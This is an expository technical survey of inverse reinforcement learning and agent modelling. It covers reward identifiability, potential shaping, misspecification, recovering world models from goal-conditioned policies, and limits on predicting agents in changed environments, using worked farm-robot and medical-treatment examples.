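An optimal robot reveals which action is better but not by how much. A robot that sometimes takes the worse action can reveal more, provided its mistakes become rarer as they become more costly. Policies trained with an entropy bonus behave this way. If the bonus has weight β, the best policy and its value function V satisfy

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β) and π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β)

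Taking logarithms of the second equation gives β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The Q-value is r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state, so

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and β still doesn't know V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V could be any function v. Given any v, define r by the formula. Then exp([r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]]/β) equals π(a | s) × exp(v(s)/β). The action probabilities add up to 1, so summing this expression over actions gives exp(v(s)/β), and v satisfies the first equation above. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function for this reward, and π is the best policy.

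The set of reward functions that fit the observed policy therefore has one free number for each state. Cao and colleagues also get this result by counting. With n states and m actions, the reward function consists of nm numbers, but the policy provides only n(m − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

Suppose the farm robot has β = 1 and heads for the field, or stays there, 73% of the time. Let k be v(field) − v(barn). The rewards that fit are then, apart from a constant:

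| Where the robot is and what it does | How often | Reward for any k | k = 0 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the barn, stays | 27% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the barn, crosses | 73% | 1 − k/2 | 1 | −1 |
| In the field, stays | 73% | 1 + k/2 | 1 | 3 |
| In the field, crosses | 27% | k | 0 | 4 |

With k = 0, the robot gets 1 for crossing to the field. With k = 4, it loses 1 for crossing, but being in the field at the next step is worth 4 more than being in the barn. Discounting halves the 4 to 2, so crossing is again better by 1 and the policy is the same.

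Now suppose the gate jams and opens only from the field side. A robot that tries to cross from the barn stays in the barn, so its two actions there differ only in immediate reward. It pushes at the gate 73% of the time with k = 0 and 27% of the time with k = 4.

### Potential shaping

The two columns differ by what reinforcement learning researchers call potential shaping. It adds a term that depends on a "potential" Φ, which can be any function of the state:

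R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The terms that shaping adds cancel over a whole trajectory, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policies, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant.

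With a potential of 0 in the barn and −4 in the field, shaping turns the k = 0 rewards into the k = 4 rewards. Shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, but the shaping term depends on where the robot ends up, which is why the jammed gate separates the two sets of rewards. If crossing fails, the robot is still in the barn, the shaping term is 0, and the shaped reward for pushing at the gate is 1. The −1 in the table is correct only if crossing leads to the field. Cao and colleagues explain that a reward written as r(s, a) is already an average over next states, so it is tied to the dynamics used to calculate it.

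Economists who study sequences of choices have the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and emphasizes that it holds however much data the observer has. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions. In that setting, the reward can also take any value in situations that the policy reaches with probability zero.

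### Adding assumptions or observations

One way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The robot must then get the same reward in the barn whether it stays or crosses, so 1 − k/2 must be 0 and k must be 2. The reward is therefore 0 in the barn and 2 in the field. Not every policy has such an explanation. For example, a robot that crosses from the barn 73% of the time but stays or crosses with equal probability in the field has none, because its behavior in the barn requires k = 2 and its behavior in the field requires k = 0.

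Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for a state-only reward, if one exists, to be unique up to a constant in environments where the result of each action is certain. Call two states linked if the agent can move to either one from the same state. Chains of these links must connect all the states. The farm example meets this condition because the robot can move from the barn to either place.

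An observer can instead watch the agent, or another agent with the same reward function, in a second environment. Let the discount factors be γ and γ̃ and the transition probabilities T and T̃. Cao and colleagues call the pair "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. In that case, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant. The proof writes the reward formula once for each environment and subtracts. This leaves linear equations for the two value functions, and any remaining freedom would be a solution of the equation above.

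The working gate and the jammed gate form a value-distinguishing pair. If the robot pushes at the jammed gate 73% of the time, k is 0, and if it does so half the time, k is 2. A second discount factor can replace the jammed gate. A robot with a discount factor of 0 considers only the immediate reward, so with a working gate it crosses from the barn as often as the original robot pushes at the jammed gate. But if there were a second farm with its own gate and no road connected the farms, jamming one gate would not help identify the rewards at the other farm.

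The theorem also assumes that r(s, a) stays the same when the dynamics change. If the robot gets its reward for arriving in the field, pushing at the gate no longer earns the same reward once the gate is jammed, and the observer will infer the wrong k.

Even when the condition holds, the answer may be very sensitive to errors. If the gate sticks only 1% of the time, this environment and the original one are still value-distinguishing. But the robot tries to cross from the barn 73.1% of the time if k is 0 and 72.9% if k is 4, so telling these two values of k apart would take tens of thousands of observations. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policy don't cause large errors in the reward.

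A task with a fixed end can supply similar information within one environment, because the future matters less as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues require the reward function to be the same at every step and the observer to know any reward for the final state. Every state must also be reachable just before the end, and different sequences of actions must divide the agent's time among the states in enough independent ways. Two-step episodes that start in the barn are enough for the farm robot.

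The observer may not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that rewards learned from several environments transfer to new ones if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the reward remains ambiguous.

### Experiments that the observer designs

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. In their strongest version, the agent is optimal and its reward is a nonconstant function of the state alone. The observer can set the transition probabilities freely and see the agent's whole policy for each choice.

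To compare two states, the observer sets up the environment so that one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other state, with no way to leave the pair. The agent then settles in whichever state has the higher reward. One experiment can compare many pairs, so repeatedly halving the set of candidates soon identifies the best and worst states. In every other state, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern use lotteries to determine utilities.

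The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough. The scale and zero point of the rewards remain arbitrary.

Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest route to square x may or may not also value square y on the way. A maze in which x is far away and y is close can settle this, and a series of such mazes shows how much the agent values one relative to the other. In their simulations on a grid of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate from a single maze was typically wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Their method chooses the maze that is guaranteed to eliminate the most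 candidate rewards. They prove that it needs more experiments than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

The observer also has to assume how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three assumptions that most algorithms use, which they call behavioural models. An optimal agent takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent prefers actions with higher Q-values but sometimes takes others, and its Q-values are calculated as if it will act optimally from then on. A maximum-causal-entropy agent has an entropy bonus, like the farm robot, and its Q-values account for the randomness of its later actions.

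For the two noisy models, the rewards that fit a policy differ by potential shaping and by what Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. It can also assign any reward to results that never occur. The ambiguity is larger for the optimal model, because the reward for a bad action could always be lower and still fit the policy. For example, if a robot always picks the first of three tools, we can't tell which it would pick if the first one broke.

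| Assumed model | What the policy determines in the same environment | Errors in the model that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which policies are best, if the agent uses every optimal action | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | A wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on entropy |

The last column applies when the observer wants the complete ranking of policies or, for the optimal model, just the best ones. An error does no harm if every reward function the observer could infer is equivalent to the true one for that purpose. For example, an observer who assumes β = 2 when it is really 1 infers rewards half as large as the true ones, which doesn't affect the ranking. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong in many more ways without doing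 harm, as long as the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest.

No such tolerance exists for a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. If the observer's assumptions are right but someone then uses the reward with a slightly different discount factor or slightly different dynamics, the distance can reach 1. (For discount factors, the agent's actions must affect what happens next.)

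For example, setting k = 4,000 for the farm robot gives a reward of −1,999 for crossing from the barn, 2,001 for staying in the field and 4,000 for crossing from the field. These rewards still produce the original policy. But if the gate sticks 1% of the time, the robot almost never tries to leave the barn. And if the gate works but the discount factor is 0.49 instead of 0.5, a robot in the field almost always goes back to the barn and stays there.

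This is a worst case, since the large rewards have to cancel almost exactly to produce the observed behaviour. An observer with good reason to think that k is small can ignore it, but many inference methods don't include such a reason. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily and may be unable to find out afterwards which one an agent used. People may not discount exponentially.

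Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred utility. An agent that very slightly prefers the field might cross 50.1% of the time, and one that very slightly prefers the barn 49.9%. Their policies are almost identical, but they rank the outcomes in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this problem. Their proof uses only rewards close to zero, and they suggest that assuming a minimum size for the rewards might avoid the problem.

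### Acting without knowing the reward

The equivalence test says whether an ambiguity can cause an error, but not how costly the error would be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the set 𝓡 of rewards that fit the data and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of decision x if r is the true reward. Most existing methods pick some reward from the set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss:

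min_x max_{r ∈ 𝓡} L(r, x)

They call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the decision.

Suppose someone has to program a new robot for the farm with the jammed gate, and knows only that k is between 0 and 4. Pushing at the gate then gains between 1 and −1 per step, while staying gains 0. A programmer who assumes that k is 0 will make the robot always push, which loses 1 per step if k is really 4.

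Pushing half the time limits the worst-case loss to 0.5 per step, and no other choice does better, so the uninformativeness is 0.5. If the programmer knew that k was between 0 and 2, pushing would never be worse than staying, so the uninformativeness would be zero even though the reward would still be ambiguous.

Another option is to choose in advance which of the rewards that fit the policy to estimate. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion to single one out. This gives the estimate a definite target, but it doesn't make that reward more likely to be the agent's own.

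When the environment contains other agents, the inferred utility may not even predict behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a follower who responds to a leader's policy. A single pair of policies may not determine the follower's reward, so the goal is to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. In some games, a single pair isn't enough to guarantee finding such a reward, whichever policy the leader uses.

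All these methods depend on the observer's list of states being complete. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if the list omits something, the inferred reward can reflect the agent's beliefs or constraints. For example, a commuter who drives because she has never heard of the new bus line will appear to dislike buses.

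## How much of a world model a policy reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. An observer who already knows the goal can instead use the policy to learn about the world model, but a policy for one narrow task usually reveals little. In the umbrella problem, suppose we know the person's utilities and the forecaster's error rates, and we see the person take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy. If they maximize expected utility, they must think it rains on between 16% and 48% of days. The true figure is 30%, but someone who believed it was 45% would behave the same way.

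In an influential 1970 theorem, Conant and Ashby concluded that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows only that a good controller acts deterministically, and only under strong assumptions. A controller that always does the same thing is deterministic without modelling anything.

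### Models that only have to get values right

A designer can take advantage of how little a narrow task requires. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging a model by the calculations the agent will make with it. To evaluate a policy π, the agent repeatedly computes

Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

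where v is its current estimate of what each state is worth. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if this expression comes out the same under both in every state.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a place worth 8 or a place worth 2. A model in which the action always leads to a third place, worth 5, gives the right expected value but is wrong about where the agent will end up. The error matters if the agent gets a second task in which the three places are worth 1, 0 and 0, respectively. The action's expected value is then 0.5, but the model gives it a value of 0.

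Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. With 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities have 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters. Getting one function right under every policy imposes 100 equations, one for each state and action, so it takes at least 19 functions to determine the model. An agent with limited capacity may do better to look for a value-equivalent model than to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible, because the closest fit can miss one that the agent could represent.

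Choosing the best of several policies requires even less than value equivalence. The model only has to rank the policies correctly, which it can do even if every value it predicts is wrong.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi and also plays Atari video games. MuZero searches ahead with a learned model, which is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, but not the next position or screen.

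*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the predictions of MuZero's learned model with real outcomes in Breakout and two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The errors were close to zero over very short horizons but grew over five to ten steps, even when the model was used to evaluate MuZero's own policy. They were larger for action sequences that MuZero rarely takes. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also gave badly wrong evaluations of the better policies that the same agent learned later.

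MuZero still performs well because its learned policy steers the search towards moves to which the policy already gives high probability, and the model is most accurate for those moves. When He and colleagues removed both this guidance and the learned value estimates, so that the search relied on the model alone, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures. In Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, the pictures were good for the first few moves and then slowly blurred. In three Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball blurred or vanished, and the pictures became much worse beyond the five steps that training covers. In Gomoku, the search included impossible positions, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied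 point or playing on after someone had won.

Many of the errors in MuZero's value estimates cancel out when its search averages them, at least in Go. More search kept improving play in both board games, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations per move. MuZero's skill at Breakout is therefore poor evidence that its model is accurate in situations its policy avoids.

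### Reading a probability from a series of bets

An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals much more. Richens and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the length of the longest list.

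A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so an observer can change the goal and see how the actions change. Richens and colleagues require the policy to be deterministic and reasonably competent. For every goal up to a certain depth,

P(success under the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success under the best policy)

This is a regret bound, where δ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. The bound doesn't assume that the agent has beliefs or obeys axioms such as Savage's.

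Suppose a robot has to deal with a sticking gate that opens on 30% of pushes. To find this number from the robot's behaviour, the observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways. It can ring a bell and then get the gate open at most k times in ten pushes, or flash a light and then get it open more than k times. The first action shows which bet the robot has chosen. It can always come back for another push, so its best chance of winning each bet is a binomial probability:

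| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | more than k |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | more than k |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | more than k |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | at most k |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | at most k |

The observer raises k one step at a time and notes when the robot switches. A perfect robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the chance as 3/10, or 30%. The exact match is partly luck, because the robot would switch at 3 for any true chance between about 26% and 36%. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 30, which narrows the range to 29.6% to 30.6%.

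An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but only where the two bets have similar chances of success. If it switches at k = 2, it accepts a 38.3% chance of success when it could have had 61.7%. That is 38% lower than the best available chance, so a robot with a δ below 0.38 can't switch there.

The general error bound follows from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of openings in N pushes, p the true chance, and k\* the first k at which the agent bets on "at most k". One step earlier it bet on "at least k\*". The regret bound then requires P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) both to be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, k\* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of Np. The standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), so dividing by N gives

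|k\*/N − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

For the gate with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 16 percentage points with ten pushes and 1.6 with a thousand. A goal with N pushes has depth 2N + 1. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition model.

A policy can still fail to reveal rare events. If the gate falls off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, a robot whose goals never involve more than a hundred pushes can treat that as impossible and still choose every bet correctly.

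### False beliefs and short-sighted agents

If the robot wrongly believes that the gate opens on 60% of pushes, it will switch at k = 6. An observer who trusts the robot's competence will conclude that the true chance is about 60%, while one who knows the gate will conclude that the robot's belief is wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers agents with mistaken beliefs. If the agent nearly maximizes its chance of success according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model.

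This avoids the trade-off between beliefs and utilities because the observer sets the goal, which fixes the utility at 1 for success and 0 for failure. But this works only if the agent pursues that goal. A robot trying to fail would immediately bet on "at most 0", and the observer would conclude that the gate never opens.

The goals must also involve several steps. If the robot has to meet every goal on its next step, its policy can show only which action is most likely to work. When all its actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, whatever the chance of success. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that even an optimal policy for one-step goals gives no bounds on any transition probability.

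Researchers tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler set of bets. The average error fell from 0.171 with the least experience and the shallowest goals to 0.031 with the most experience and the deepest goals. For agents trained on only 500 steps, deeper goals reduced the error only to 0.155.

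The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, and so none met the regret bound. However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would still contain a model.

### How demanding the regret bound is

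Suppose the robot believes the gate opens on 31% of pushes when the true rate is 30%. With ten pushes, it chooses every bet correctly. With 100 pushes, it gets one bet wrong and accepts a 45% chance of success when it could have had 55%. With 10,000 pushes, it bets on "more than 3,099" and succeeds 1.5% of the time, when the other bet would have succeeded 98.5% of the time. Keeping δ fixed as the goals get deeper therefore requires more and more accurate beliefs. This is why the theorem works, but it also means that few agents will satisfy the condition for very deep goals.

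In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a suboptimal deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, then for every δ below 1 it violates the regret bound at some depth. They argue that real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly, so we shouldn't ask for a guarantee about everything.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose highest achievable chance of success depends only on that transition. Where an agent does well on these goals, the error in the estimate has one part that shrinks like 1/N and another proportional to δ. The procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent in an environment the observer already understands but can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar one. For transitions that fail the check, they show that any model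 consistent with the agent's behaviour must differ noticeably from the true one.

The condition can also be relaxed to require only low average regret over the betting goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that this is enough to recover the transition probabilities with low average error, so complete failure at a few goals does little harm. The part of the error bound that comes from regret doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows, so deeper goals can't make up for frequent bad bets.

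### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent that can see the state. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that randomize, the proof requires δ below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about the gate.

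Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. The observer can let the robot choose between betting on one opening and betting on a run of s failures. If the true chance of an opening is 30%, three failures in a row have a probability of 34% and four have a probability of 24%. A perfect robot therefore bets on the failures when s is 3 and on the opening when s is 4. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the chance of an opening is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

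The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, a robot with no sensors can ring the bell or flash the light and then wander at random. With no time limit, it will eventually push the gate ten times without knowing it. Only the first decision matters, and to get it right the robot has to bet as if it knew how often the gate opens.

As Cifuentes acknowledges, this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the robot can observe, a robot without sensors could be optimal whatever the gate did. A penalty for taking a long time might also undo the result.

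Nayebi studies tests about observations and reaches a weaker conclusion. Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, so low regret on such tests doesn't determine the hidden transition probabilities. But low regret does require the agent's memory to distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. If whether a machine's alarm sounded yesterday affects how likely it is to sound today, and the tests are about today's alarm, an agent with low regret must remember whether it sounded yesterday.

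### Agents that adapt to changed environments

In these theorems the goals vary and the environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt proved a related result in 2024 for agents that face changes in the environment. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarizes it, an agent with low regret across a family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. An intervention is a change to the process that generates the agent's data, such as fixing a variable at a certain value.

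Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the state consists of a room's temperature and a thermometer reading. To pursue new goals in the same room, an agent only needs to know how likely each combination of temperature and reading is after each action. These probabilities generally don't show whether the temperature causes the reading or the other way round. The agent needs to know this when the environment changes, for example when someone holds a match to the thermometer.

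Neither kind of test can generally show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Nayebi shows that even perfect transition probabilities generally don't determine this. If two buttons each open a door half the time, a policy can reveal both probabilities but not whether the second button would have worked on an occasion when the first one failed.

### Recoverable, stored and used

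Representation theorems, including Halpern and Piermont's for causal beliefs, give a model that fits the agent's preferences, whether or not that model is true. The extraction theorems start from measured success, which connects the recovered model to the real environment. They don't show how the agent produces its choices, which could come from a lookup table like the one for the umbrella problem. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

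Disagreements on this point are partly about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term for anything from a video generator to a policy that contains a model only implicitly.

Looking inside an agent can provide more evidence than observing its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which one can recover the environment's dynamics from the Q-values of an agent that learned to pursue many goals without an explicit model. The mathematics resembles the count for value equivalence. Each goal has its own Q-values, which give one linear equation in the unknown transition probabilities for each state and action. With enough sufficiently different goals, the equations have a single solution. The method doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state or that don't learn Q-values.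 It also shows only that the Q-values contain this information, since an agent can act on them without solving the equations.

It is hard to name a deployed system that is known to meet the conditions of the extraction theorems. Checking the regret bound directly requires knowing the best possible chance of success for each goal, which usually means already having the model one hoped to extract. The theorems also assume an agent that receives its goal, or a label for its environment, as an explicit input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes that label and lets the agent see only its own history, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in its memory. An observer then can't extract the model by changing the label and watching what the agent does.

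## Predicting behaviour in new situations

Knowing an agent's utility function, and that the agent has accurate beliefs about what each of its actions does in the training environment, may not be enough to predict what the agent will do when the environment changes. At best, the extraction theorems of Richens and colleagues could give an observer roughly this knowledge. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such an observer can predict.

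### Accurate beliefs about training

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's world model as a structural causal model, the kind that Halpern and Piermont derive from preferences. A rule computes each variable from some of the others and from hidden factors, which have their own probabilities. An intervention fixes one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged, so the model also covers situations that never occurred in training.

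An agent is grounded if its world model is right about the effects of all its decisions in the training environment:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables, P_d for their true probabilities when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the agent's world model. A grounded agent has accurate beliefs about what its decisions lead to, but it can still be wrong about why. Bellot and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an agent is grounded if it was explicitly trained in that environment with reinforcement learning. The observer also needs data on every decision, so the agent must have tried each one at least occasionally.

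Suppose the environment changes. The preference gap between decisions d and d\* is the expected utility of d minus that of d\* in the changed environment, calculated with the agent's own world model. The observer doesn't know that model, but can look for the smallest gap among all the models that fit the training data. If that gap is above zero, the agent won't choose d\*. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

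### Two world models for the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether a patient recovers. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can see which type a patient is. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training, and which would work if a second drug made everyone's blood pressure high, according to two different world models.

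| Type | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | With the drug, "pro-B" model | With the drug, "pro-A" model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | low | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | low | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | high | both | both | both |
| 5 | low | neither | B only | A only |

In training, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Both models give these figures, and the same success rates for each treatment at each blood pressure, so no amount of training data can distinguish the models.

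The two models give different answers for patients who take the second drug. In the pro-B model, A has an expected utility of 0.2 and B has 0.8. In the pro-A model, A has 0.8 and B has 0.4, so A becomes the better choice. Bellot and colleagues treat the pro-B model as true, so an AI with the pro-A model would have a false belief that nothing in its training could have corrected. In the gambler's two descriptions, a difference in beliefs was offset by a difference in utilities, whereas here the utility is the same in both models and only the causes differ.

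### How common the new condition was

The drug changes nothing for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already high. They make up 40% of patients, and their outcomes alone make A worth at least 0.2 and B at least 0.4. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to treatment at high blood pressure, so each treatment might work for all of them or for none. With the drug, A is therefore worth between 0.2 and 0.8, and B between 0.4 and 1. B's advantage over A could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

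Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this calculation. Let z be the value at which the intervention fixes a variable, and let Y be the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out d\* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] > P_d\*(z) E_d\*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d\*(z)

The left-hand side is the worst case for d and the right-hand side is the best case for d\*. If no decision d satisfies the condition, there are always two world models that fit the data and disagree about which decision is better. (When the agent also sees a context c, such as the patient's age, the formula uses P(c, z) in place of P(z) in the terms with Y, and divides each side by P(c, z) + 1 − P(z) for its own decision. The observer doesn't know how many of the changed cases would show that context.)

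The answer depends heavily on how common z was in training. Suppose a share q of the patients had high blood pressure, and B worked for all of these patients and A for half. The observer can then rule out A if q > q/2 + 1 − q, so q must be above two-thirds. If q is 70%, the smallest gap is 0.05, just enough to predict B. Even if A never worked at high blood pressure, q would have to be above a half. These thresholds are hard to meet because people mostly want predictions about circumstances that were rare in training. Prediction is harder still if the agent only roughly maximizes expected utility, since an agent that reliably notices only differences above 0.1 might choose A despite a gap of 0.05.

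Training in several environments can narrow the observer's range. Suppose the new patients all have high blood pressure and all follow a low-salt diet, and 20% of patients in ordinary training met both conditions. The observer's range for each treatment is then 0.8 wide. If the agent is also grounded in a trial that put everyone on the diet, and 70% of the patients in the trial had high blood pressure, the range shrinks to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that such a trial never gives worse bounds than ordinary training, and that the observer can use whichever environment gives the better bound for each decision.

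At the other extreme, the agent may learn that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how. The observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data were. For example, the agent might believe that the change reverses the blood pressure of everyone except type 3 patients, and that A works and B fails for everyone at their new blood pressure. These beliefs fit the training data perfectly, and under them the gap in favour of B is −1, the lowest possible value. Another model fits the data equally well and gives a gap of +1.

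Having partial information about the change is an intermediate case. In one version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure, and knows this figure. For patients with high blood pressure, the gap is at least −0.55 in favour of B and at least −1 in favour of A. The method used to calculate these bounds isn't exact, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

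Assumptions about causes can narrow the predictions further. If the agent believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it will expect the drug to give everyone the success rates of patients who already had high blood pressure. Those rates are 50% for A and 100% for B, so it will choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker causal assumptions also narrow the bounds.

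The bounds cover every world model that fits the data, however contrived, which Bellot and colleagues acknowledge may be a limitation. Someone who thinks simple models are more likely could make a confident prediction where the theorem allows none, but the confidence would come from that assumption, because the agent's behaviour fits the other models equally well. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety tests. If the set of hypotheses about a system is rich enough, some of them make the same predictions throughout a finite test and different predictions elsewhere.

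### Slightly wrong beliefs and proxy goals

Real agents are unlikely to be perfectly grounded and may not pursue exactly the utility the observer recorded. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example for both cases.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, known utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximately grounded agent, known utility | −0.55 | −0.88 |
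| Grounded agent, proxy utility | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded agent, unknown utility | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the agent's probability for any event under either treatment can be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated the figures in this row by sampling beliefs within that limit, so they slightly understate the uncertainty. B's guaranteed 0.4 can fall to 0.3 and A's best case can rise from 0.8 to 0.9, so the exact minimum is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The exact minimum in the other column is −0.9.

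For the proxy utility, suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the marker that doctors record, and that when the marker classes a patient as healthy, the AI also considers the patient healthy at least 90% of the time. B's guaranteed 0.4 then falls to 0.36. A's best case rises to 1, because the AI might consider patients healthy when the marker classes them as ill. The gap in favour of B can be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. The observer needs to assume the 90% agreement only for the training environment, since the bounds already allow for any relationship between the proxy and the marker after the change.

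The numbers get only a little worse in each case, but the example was already unpredictable. In the version where 70% of patients have high blood pressure, the smallest gap is 0.05, and either change would make the AI unpredictable.

### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether an agent considers its own decisions fair or harmful. Some definitions of fairness and harm depend on what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances, and an observer can infer little from the agent's behaviour about what it believes would have happened.

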